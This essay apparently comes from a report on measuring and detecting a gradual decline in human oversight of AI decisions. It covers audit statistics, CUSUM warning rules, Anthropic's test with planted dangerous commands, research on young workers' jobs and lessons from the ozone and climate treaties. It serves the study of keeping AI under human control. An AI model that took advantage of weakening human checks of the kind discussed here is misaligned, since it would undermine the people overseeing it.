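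In the monthly audit, the auditors examine 1,800 decisions a year. Suppose they change the definition every year, classify each year's decisions under both the outgoing and the incoming definition, and find that one decision in ten counts under only one. Their estimate of each step then has an error of about 0.7 points. After eight changes, the accumulated error is about 2 points, compared with a real fall of 8 or 9. Allowing for this error, the auditors would detect the slower fall after roughly 9 years, instead of 174.

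Researchers who have kept the underlying data can also recalculate old figures under the new definition. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of how AI is affecting young Americans' jobs, does this. Its headline figure for the relative decline in employment among the most exposed young workers rose from 13% to 16% in earlier versions, and to 19% in the 2026 version. But the researchers had switched to a simpler measure, under which the first figure would have been 15%. On that measure, the gap grew by 4 points in less than a year, rather than the 6 points between the first and last headline figures.

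Side-by-side measurement works only if someone knows that the definition has changed. Weatherhead and colleagues warn that their method for steps is unsuitable for instruments that drift slowly. If auditors' growing leniency about what counts as substantive adds 1 point a year to the measured figure, the record will look flat during a real fall of 1 point a year. Yearly blind re-marking, as in the caseworkers' test, would catch this drift.

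### When the step is real

Some sudden changes in the record are part of the decline. Suppose that every January the government introduces a more capable AI model, officials trust it more, and the share of decisions they check drops by 2 percentage points, then stays level until the next model. After five years, the share has fallen by 10 percentage points. But if an analyst treats each January as a change of instrument and lets the fitted line jump there, the estimated trend will be zero however long the record is, because the share is level between jumps.

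Classifying the same decisions under both definitions also helps to prevent this mistake. Officials have already handled those decisions, so any difference between the two results must come from the definition. The auditors can subtract that difference and leave the rest of the step in the record. They may be unable to do this if the new model comes with new software that no longer logs which documents an official opened, because they could not apply the old definition to decisions made with it. Introducing the new measure a few months before the new model would be safer.

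*Who's in Charge?* found a rise in worrying conversations around the release of two new Claude models. The rise may have come from changes in users' trust in AI or in which users gave feedback. An increase in trust would be part of the signal, but a change in who gave feedback would be a flaw in the measurement. An analyst who removed any jump at the release date would remove any real signal in it along with the flaw.

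The drop in approvals caused by Claude Code's switch to auto mode is a real change in what people do, so it belongs in a record of human checks. Whether the software that replaced those checks works better is a separate question.

### A loss that doubles every year

A decline may also speed up. In this version of the illustration, the share of decisions given a substantive check is half a percentage point below its original 60% in January 2026, and the shortfall doubles every year. It reaches 1 point in 2027, 2 in 2028, 4 in 2029 and 8 in 2030. Eight points is twice the noise in a single monthly audit, so by that threshold the decline emerges after four years.

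Two years later, the shortfall is 32 points. If the government needs those two years to hire and train more officials, the share falls from 52% to 28% in the meantime. A steady fall that also reached 8 points in 2030 would reach only 12 points by 2032.

Averaging the latest 12 months reduces the noise from 4 points to 1.2. The average lags behind the current shortfall because it includes months when the shortfall was smaller, but it still exceeds twice its own noise in the autumn of 2028, when the current shortfall is 3.2 points. Two years after that date, the shortfall is about 13 points, compared with 32 two years after the later detection date found without averaging. Detecting the decline this early depends on knowing the original 60% accurately, so the auditors would need a good record from before the decline.

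A share's losses cannot keep doubling for long. In this example, the share would reach zero before the end of 2032. The number of unchecked decisions can keep growing quickly for longer, because the total number of decisions can also grow. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, or roughly three doublings, in little more than a year.

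### Using measured numbers

A few existing records can replace some of the assumed inputs. At the same software company, the share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% between January 2024 and April 2026. If it fell steadily, the rate was about 9 points a year. With the 4-point noise from the illustration, a fall that fast takes about 16 months to detect, which is less than the 28 months of data the company has.

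The published figures do not include the normal month-to-month variation. The company handled about 7,000 changes a month, so chance alone would contribute less than a percentage point. A steady fall of this size would take more than 28 months to detect only if monthly variation from all causes reached nearly 10 percentage points. The company's decline in human review is therefore probably detectable already. This does not establish a general trend, since Bodkin and colleagues found no such fall for ordinary contributors to public AI projects.

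In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, 1,053 testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, with a standard deviation due to chance of about 1.1 points. If Anthropic repeated the test every year and the true rate fell by 1 point a year, it would take 5.3 years to detect the fall, when the rate would be about 8%. This assumes that the testers are equally careful and the commands equally obvious every year. If differences between years added 2 points of noise, detection would take nearly 9 years, and the testers would by then be blocking only about 5% of the commands.

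A decline in what people can do without AI would take longer to detect than a decline in checking. The yearly test of 50 caseworkers described earlier has noise of about 2.1 points, so it would take a little over 8 years to detect a fall of 1 point a year. If the test began in January 2028, it would detect the fall in 2036, while a monthly audit begun at the same time could detect an equally fast fall in checking in 2033. For about three years, the government could know that officials were checking less but be unable to show that they had also become less capable.

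All these calculations still assume the rate of decline, except those for the software company. Nobody has tracked planted errors or unaided performance with a consistent test for long enough to measure that rate.

### What happened with young workers' jobs

Researchers have already spent several years looking for another slow effect of AI, on the jobs of young workers. Their records are much better than any record of human oversight. They include monthly payroll data on millions of people that begin before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and several countries collect similar statistics. These jobs also matter for oversight, since someone who never gets a junior job may never learn to judge AI's work.

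Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81.

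They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, so the gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them.

The decline's pattern resembles the fingerprints climate scientists look for. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it is smaller among older workers. In occupations where people use AI mainly to help them work, employment is flat or rising. Higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce this combination.

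Even so, the evidence that AI caused the decline is weaker after adjusting for education. In an analysis that also used data from before 2021, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, five times the standard error. When the researchers allowed for how many workers in each occupation have a degree, the estimate halved to 9 points, only 1.7 times its standard error. Something other than AI may have reduced hiring of young graduates. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education, adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI.

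The gap between more and less exposed occupations had also moved before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its earlier level, so the later decline is not just a recovery from an unusual period. But the earlier movement shows that the gap can change a lot without generative AI. The standard error does not include this ordinary variation over time, because it measures differences between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) say the diagnosis that AI is responsible for the decline is flawed.

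Results from other countries are mixed. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

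*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the patterns had begun before AI was widely available. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether more recent ones came from AI, the recovery from the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less since chatbots became popular, regardless of exposure to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* takes its title from the conclusion of a newer Statistics Canada study.

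These findings do not necessarily conflict. AI could reduce the hiring of young people in some occupations without changing total employment, and firms in different countries may be adopting it at different speeds. In June 2026, DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

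The first version of the American study appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Four years after the release, researchers still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. If a monthly audit detected a fall in human checks in 2031, researchers might only then start to debate its cause.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate scientists have a theory of the signal that they have tested against decades of observations. Theories of how AI affects human oversight are much less developed. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could reduce human influence, but these pressures do not imply any particular rate of decline, such as 1 point a year. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might also improve oversight.

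Without such a theory, early data can fit very different futures. The example shortfall starts at half a point and doubles every year, so it grows by half a point during 2026, just as it would under a steady decline of half a point a year. The doubling shortfall reaches 8 points in 2030, but the steady one would take until 2041. Climate scientists can use physics to decide which curve is more plausible, while oversight researchers can only calculate a date for each curve and wait for more data.

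Unlike the weather, people also react to being measured. Suppose the audit counts an opened file as evidence of a check, and officials respond by opening more files without reading them. If these empty checks added 1 point a year to the measured share, they would completely hide a real fall of 1 point a year, no matter how long the audit ran.

Measurement can also improve oversight. Officials who know that auditors might ask them to explain a decision may read the evidence more carefully, so the audit no longer measures how carefully they would have read without it. An office that starts auditing and introduces AI in the same month could see a flat record because the audit raises checking by as much as the AI lowers it. If the office then stopped the audit to save money, checking might fall quickly, and nobody would be measuring it. Starting the audit a year or two before introducing the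 AI would let the office estimate the audit's effect separately.

The remaining problem is that most of the records of how people supervise AI belong to the companies that sell or use it. Those companies decide when a record begins, how to define a check and whether to keep publishing the results. They can also have an interest in what the results show, as Anthropic did in its test of manual approval. By contrast, anyone can download the main global temperature records, which is why two teams could analyse many of the same measurements and publish different conclusions about whether warming has sped up.

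Companies may not notice a decline in oversight from the figures they normally watch. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of excessive deference. A company that judged its AI by user approval could therefore see its results improve as people deferred more.

The research on young workers also relies on private records, from ADP, and the sample has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check it against national surveys, where the employment gap was smaller. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, traces the difference between the sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in one of the surveys. The team has also committed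 to updating its main results every month. Researchers who study human checks on AI have no national survey to compare a company's figures with.

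## Setting a warning rule and acting before a trend is proved

In the example audits, a slow decline that began in 2026 became detectable only in the 2030s. An oversight official who does not want to wait that long can act on weaker evidence of a decline, or act on a forecast before the record contains any evidence.

### Accepting more false alarms

The z of 3.3 in the detection formula is the sum of about 2, which limits false alarms, and 1.3, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a real trend. The usual two-sided test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, split equally between false rises and false falls. An official who worries only about falls can use a one-sided test and accept a 10% chance of a false alarm. Both parts of z are then 1.28, so z falls to about 2.56 and the wait shortens to (2.56 ÷ 3.3)^(2/3), or 84%, of its original length.

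A looser standard of proof shortens the wait by only 16%. In the monthly audit, a fall of 1 point a year would take 4.7 years to detect instead of 5.6, while false reports of a fall would become four times as common. The wait changes little because a trend estimate becomes more precise very quickly as the record grows.

A lower standard also makes each alarm less reliable. Suppose 20 of a government's 100 benefits offices are really checking less. With 90% power, the usual test and the looser one would each find about 18 of them. The usual test would wrongly flag about two of the other 80 offices, while the looser one would flag about eight, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer audit, but not if it leads the government to withdraw an AI system.

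### Why testing every month multiplies false alarms

These error rates apply to a single test on a date chosen in advance. If the official repeats the test every month and acts on the first significant result, each month brings another chance of a false alarm.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but at least one of the five gave a false alarm in 16.5% of the simulations. Five tests on separate sets of tosses would have given a rate of about 23%. The rate was lower here because each later test reused the earlier tosses.

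Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which people chose at random between invented political candidates, so there was no real effect to find. Testing after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a false alarm in about 35% of the simulations. With no limit on the number of tests, the chance eventually reaches 100% (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015).

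Both simulation studies also tried tests designed for continuous monitoring, which kept false alarms below 5%. These tests work like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching £20, however long the betting continues. The researcher therefore raises an alarm only when the gambler's total reaches £20.

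The drawback for an audit is that oversight might stay stable for years before it declines. The gambler tends to lose money during those years and has to win it back before raising an alarm.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, avoids this by forgetting evidence of stability. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets out the steps, which for a fall in human checks are as follows:

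1. Establish the normal level and the noise from a period of stability. In the monthly audit these are 60% and 4 points.
2. Each month, work out how many standard deviations the reading is below normal.
3. Subtract half the size of the step that the rule is meant to catch. For a step of one standard deviation, subtract 0.5.
4. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
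5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a fixed threshold.

In this invented example the threshold is 2.85, which gives about one false alarm in 100 months.

| Month | Share checked | Standard deviations below normal | After subtracting 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 61% | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
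| 5 | 54% | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 56% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 53% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The alarm comes in month 7, although no single reading was even two standard deviations below normal.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an approximation for the average delay after a sudden step. When the size of the step is measured in standard deviations, it becomes

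delay ≈ ln(months between false alarms) ÷ (step² ÷ 2)

For a step of one standard deviation and one false alarm in 100 months, the delay is ln(100)/0.5, or about 9 months. The divisor, 0.5, is the average evidence that each new reading adds.

The approximation is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A more exact formula in Bourazas's course gives a delay of about 6 months with the threshold of 2.85. A rule with the same rate of false alarms that looked only at the latest month would take about 11 months.

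If a government ran the rule separately in fifty offices, each with one false alarm every 100 months, it would get a false alarm every two months. Raising the threshold until the fifty offices together produced only one every 100 months would lengthen each office's detection delay from 6 months to about 14.

Autocorrelation also causes false alarms, because a run of low months pushes the total up. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cuts the time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and add up only the prediction errors. But after a fall, the predictions soon adapt to the new level, so the errors reflect only part of the fall. With a correlation of 0.5, the delay in detecting a sudden fall of one standard deviation triples, from about 9 months to about 28.

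### Why a slow drift takes longer

Each month the rule subtracts half a standard deviation, which is more than a slow drift contributes at first. In the monthly audit, a fall of 1 point a year takes two years to reach that amount, and until then the running total tends to return to zero.

Small shortfalls are hard to detect even when they stay constant. R Documentation's *xcusum.arl* reproduces results from 1982 for a CUSUM chart that detects both rises and falls. On average, the chart detected a step of one standard deviation after 8.4 readings, half a standard deviation after 27, and a quarter after 74.

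Subtracting less makes the rule more sensitive to drift. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces figures from 1992 for a rule that subtracts 0.25 and has a threshold of 8. This rule gives a false alarm about once in 740 readings. It took 35 readings to detect a drift of 0.02 standard deviations per reading, which is close to 1 point a year in the monthly audit. The alarm would come after about three years, when the share had fallen by 3 points. An ordinary trend test would need four years to have a 50% chance of detecting the same drift.

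This comparison favors the cumulative-sum rule because it assumes that the auditors already know the normal level, whereas the trend test estimates both the level and the slope from the same readings. If the auditors believed the normal level was 60% when it was 59%, they would add a shortfall of 0.25 every month, which would cancel the amount they subtract. By Bourazas's formula, false alarms would then come about every 84 months instead of every 740. Even after 16 months of stable readings, the estimate of the normal level would have a standard error of 1 point, so the rule works best in an office that began its audit several years before it introduced AI.

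If the decline speeds up, each month adds more evidence than the last. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the theory to changes that keep growing, such as the start of a new wave in a pandemic. When a shortfall doubles every year, each reading carries four times as much evidence as one taken a year earlier, so most of the evidence still arrives late.

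### What governments knew when they signed two treaties

A warning rule cannot give an alarm until the record has changed, but governments have sometimes acted earlier, based on a mechanism and a forecast. The best-known examples are the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which differ in what was known and in what governments promised.

| | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Climate convention, June 1992 |
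|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, a prediction from 1974 | Greenhouse gases trap heat, a subject of research since the 19th century |
| Observed change | A large seasonal loss over Antarctica, but no significant loss over the middle latitudes | Warming of 0.3 to 0.6°C since the late 19th century |
| Still unproved | That CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss | That the warming was more than natural variability |
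| Commitment | Binding controls on eight chemicals | A general objective, with no binding cuts |
| Later finding | Losses over the northern middle latitudes, March 1988 | A "discernible" human influence, 1995 |

In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, writes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. Most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

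About two weeks after the treaty was signed, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen between 1969 and 1986. Those measurements were taken before the treaty, so part of the delay in finding the decline came from analysing them.

Benedick calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol preventive action based on theories rather than proven facts. That is true of the middle latitudes, but the negotiators already knew that ozone had fallen sharply over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery of the ozone hole spurred governments to add controls to a 1985 convention that had none. Governments therefore acted after scientists had detected the ozone loss but before they had attributed it to CFCs.

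The ozone hole also shows how an automatic warning can fail. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had not signalled the collapse in ozone because their computers rejected any reading too far below what the models predicted. An audit of human oversight could miss a real decline in the same way if it discards months with implausible readings as errors.

In 1992 climate scientists understood how greenhouse gases warm the planet but could not yet separate that warming from natural variability. The IPCC had judged in its first assessment, in 1990, that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Under Article 3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a lack of full scientific certainty should nevertheless not be a reason for postponing precautionary measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The measures should also be cost-effective.

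The IPCC first reported a "discernible human influence on global climate" in 1995, three years after governments had agreed to that clause, but cautioned that the signal was still emerging from the noise. The argument continued after the finding, with an industry group accusing the chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, of altering the text improperly. Other IPCC authors and leading members of the American Meteorological Society defended him.

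Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising under the climate convention, while governments eventually phased out most ozone-depleting chemicals. Grundmann (2018) argues in *Ozone and climate governance* that the difference had less to do with science than with the nature of the two problems. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. American producers already faced a spray-can ban and wanted similar rules for their European competitors. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from energy, transport, farming and housing in every country.

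Human oversight of AI has features of both. A few companies develop the leading models, but every organisation that uses them decides for itself how closely to check their work. The theory that predicts harm is also less well established than ozone chemistry.

### The case for acting early on AI oversight

The main argument for acting early is that lost skills and institutions are slow to rebuild. An office that has stopped training people to decide claims unaided may have to find instructors and write new materials before it can start again.

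This delay adds to the time needed for detection. Suppose the share of decisions that officials check is falling by 4 points a year, and training enough new reviewers takes three years. The cumulative-sum rule for slow drifts would give an alarm after about 16 months, when the share had fallen by about 5 points. If the fall continued during the training, the share would lose another 12 points, so better statistics could prevent at most about 5 of the 17 points lost.

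A loss may also be sudden. Benedick recalls that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled before any effect on ozone was evident, and then the ozone collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues list possible thresholds in human influence as an open research question. For example, an office might cope with fewer and fewer experienced caseworkers until the last one who can train others retires. Nobody has shown that oversight behaves this way, but if it did, a warning rule that relies on gradual decline would give little notice.

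### The case against

Checks take time and money. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and wants to raise the share it fully reviews from 60% to 80%. If each review takes half an hour, the extra 20,000 reviews require 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time caseworkers. Those caseworkers could otherwise shorten the wait for a decision. If the AI is more accurate than they are, some of their corrections will introduce errors.

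IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) acknowledges that precaution means giving up tangible benefits. Kulveit and colleagues, who are among those most worried about humans losing influence, make a similar point about AI. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI autonomy in some areas. But they expect that the more value these limits sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them. They also expect the limits to work poorly if only some countries adopt them, and see them mainly as stopgaps.

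Early rules can also distort the measures used to detect a trend. If the government rewards offices for fully reviewing 60% of claims, caseworkers can reach the target by choosing the simplest ones. The review rate would stay at 60% while errors in the complicated claims went unnoticed. An office can reduce this risk by having independent auditors choose the sample of claims after the decisions are made, and by not using the results to decide pay or promotions.

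These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern measures of different cost. A step that would prevent a loss is worth taking on average if

probability of the decline > cost of the step ÷ loss it would prevent

A step that costs a fiftieth of the loss from a decline in human oversight is justified if the chance of that decline exceeds 2%, and one that costs half the loss is justified only if the chance exceeds 50%. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of this chance, so the case is much stronger for steps that cost little relative to the loss.

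### Cheap steps to take before an alarm

Three fairly cheap steps would make a later decline easier to detect or to reverse.

| Step | Cost | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start records now | About one full-time auditor, if 150 decisions a month take an hour each | Establishes the normal level | Does not maintain anyone's skills |
| Keep measures stable | Some double classification when a definition changes | Keeps old and new readings comparable | Cannot help if the old kind of work disappears |
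| Keep a group working without AI | Slower decisions, and possibly more errors | Provides a comparison and preserves skills | A small group can shrink or start using AI |

Starting records is the most urgent step, because no later spending can recover a measurement from before AI arrived. An office that can't afford a full audit could at least save a random sample of case files and activity logs each month for auditors to classify later. Keeping measures stable costs even less, but it requires someone with the authority to refuse or postpone changes to how they are defined.

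A group that works without AI costs more, but it is the only one of the three steps that preserves skills, and it also improves detection. Suppose ten randomly chosen caseworkers keep deciding claims without AI, while a panel of 50 colleagues uses AI. Both groups take the same unaided test each year. An unusually hard test lowers both groups' scores, so its effect cancels out of the difference between them. With 5 points of noise in each person's score, the difference between the group averages has noise of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the panel's average alone. If the panel loses 1 point a year and the ten lose nothing, detection takes a little over 7 years instead of a little over 8.

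The office should also decide in advance what it will do when an alarm comes. At a low threshold, auditors could re-mark old cases and look for a change in definition. At a higher one, the office could release money for more reviewers. Pielke describes a precedent for settling the default early in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol, amendments to the US Clean Air Act made regulation of threats to the ozone layer the default despite scientific uncertainty.

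The Montreal Protocol was designed to change. Expert panels reviewed the evidence periodically, and governments later expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. An office could likewise begin with modest checks and review them every two years. It could relax the most expensive checks if there has been no alarm and the record is precise enough to have revealed a decline large enough to matter.
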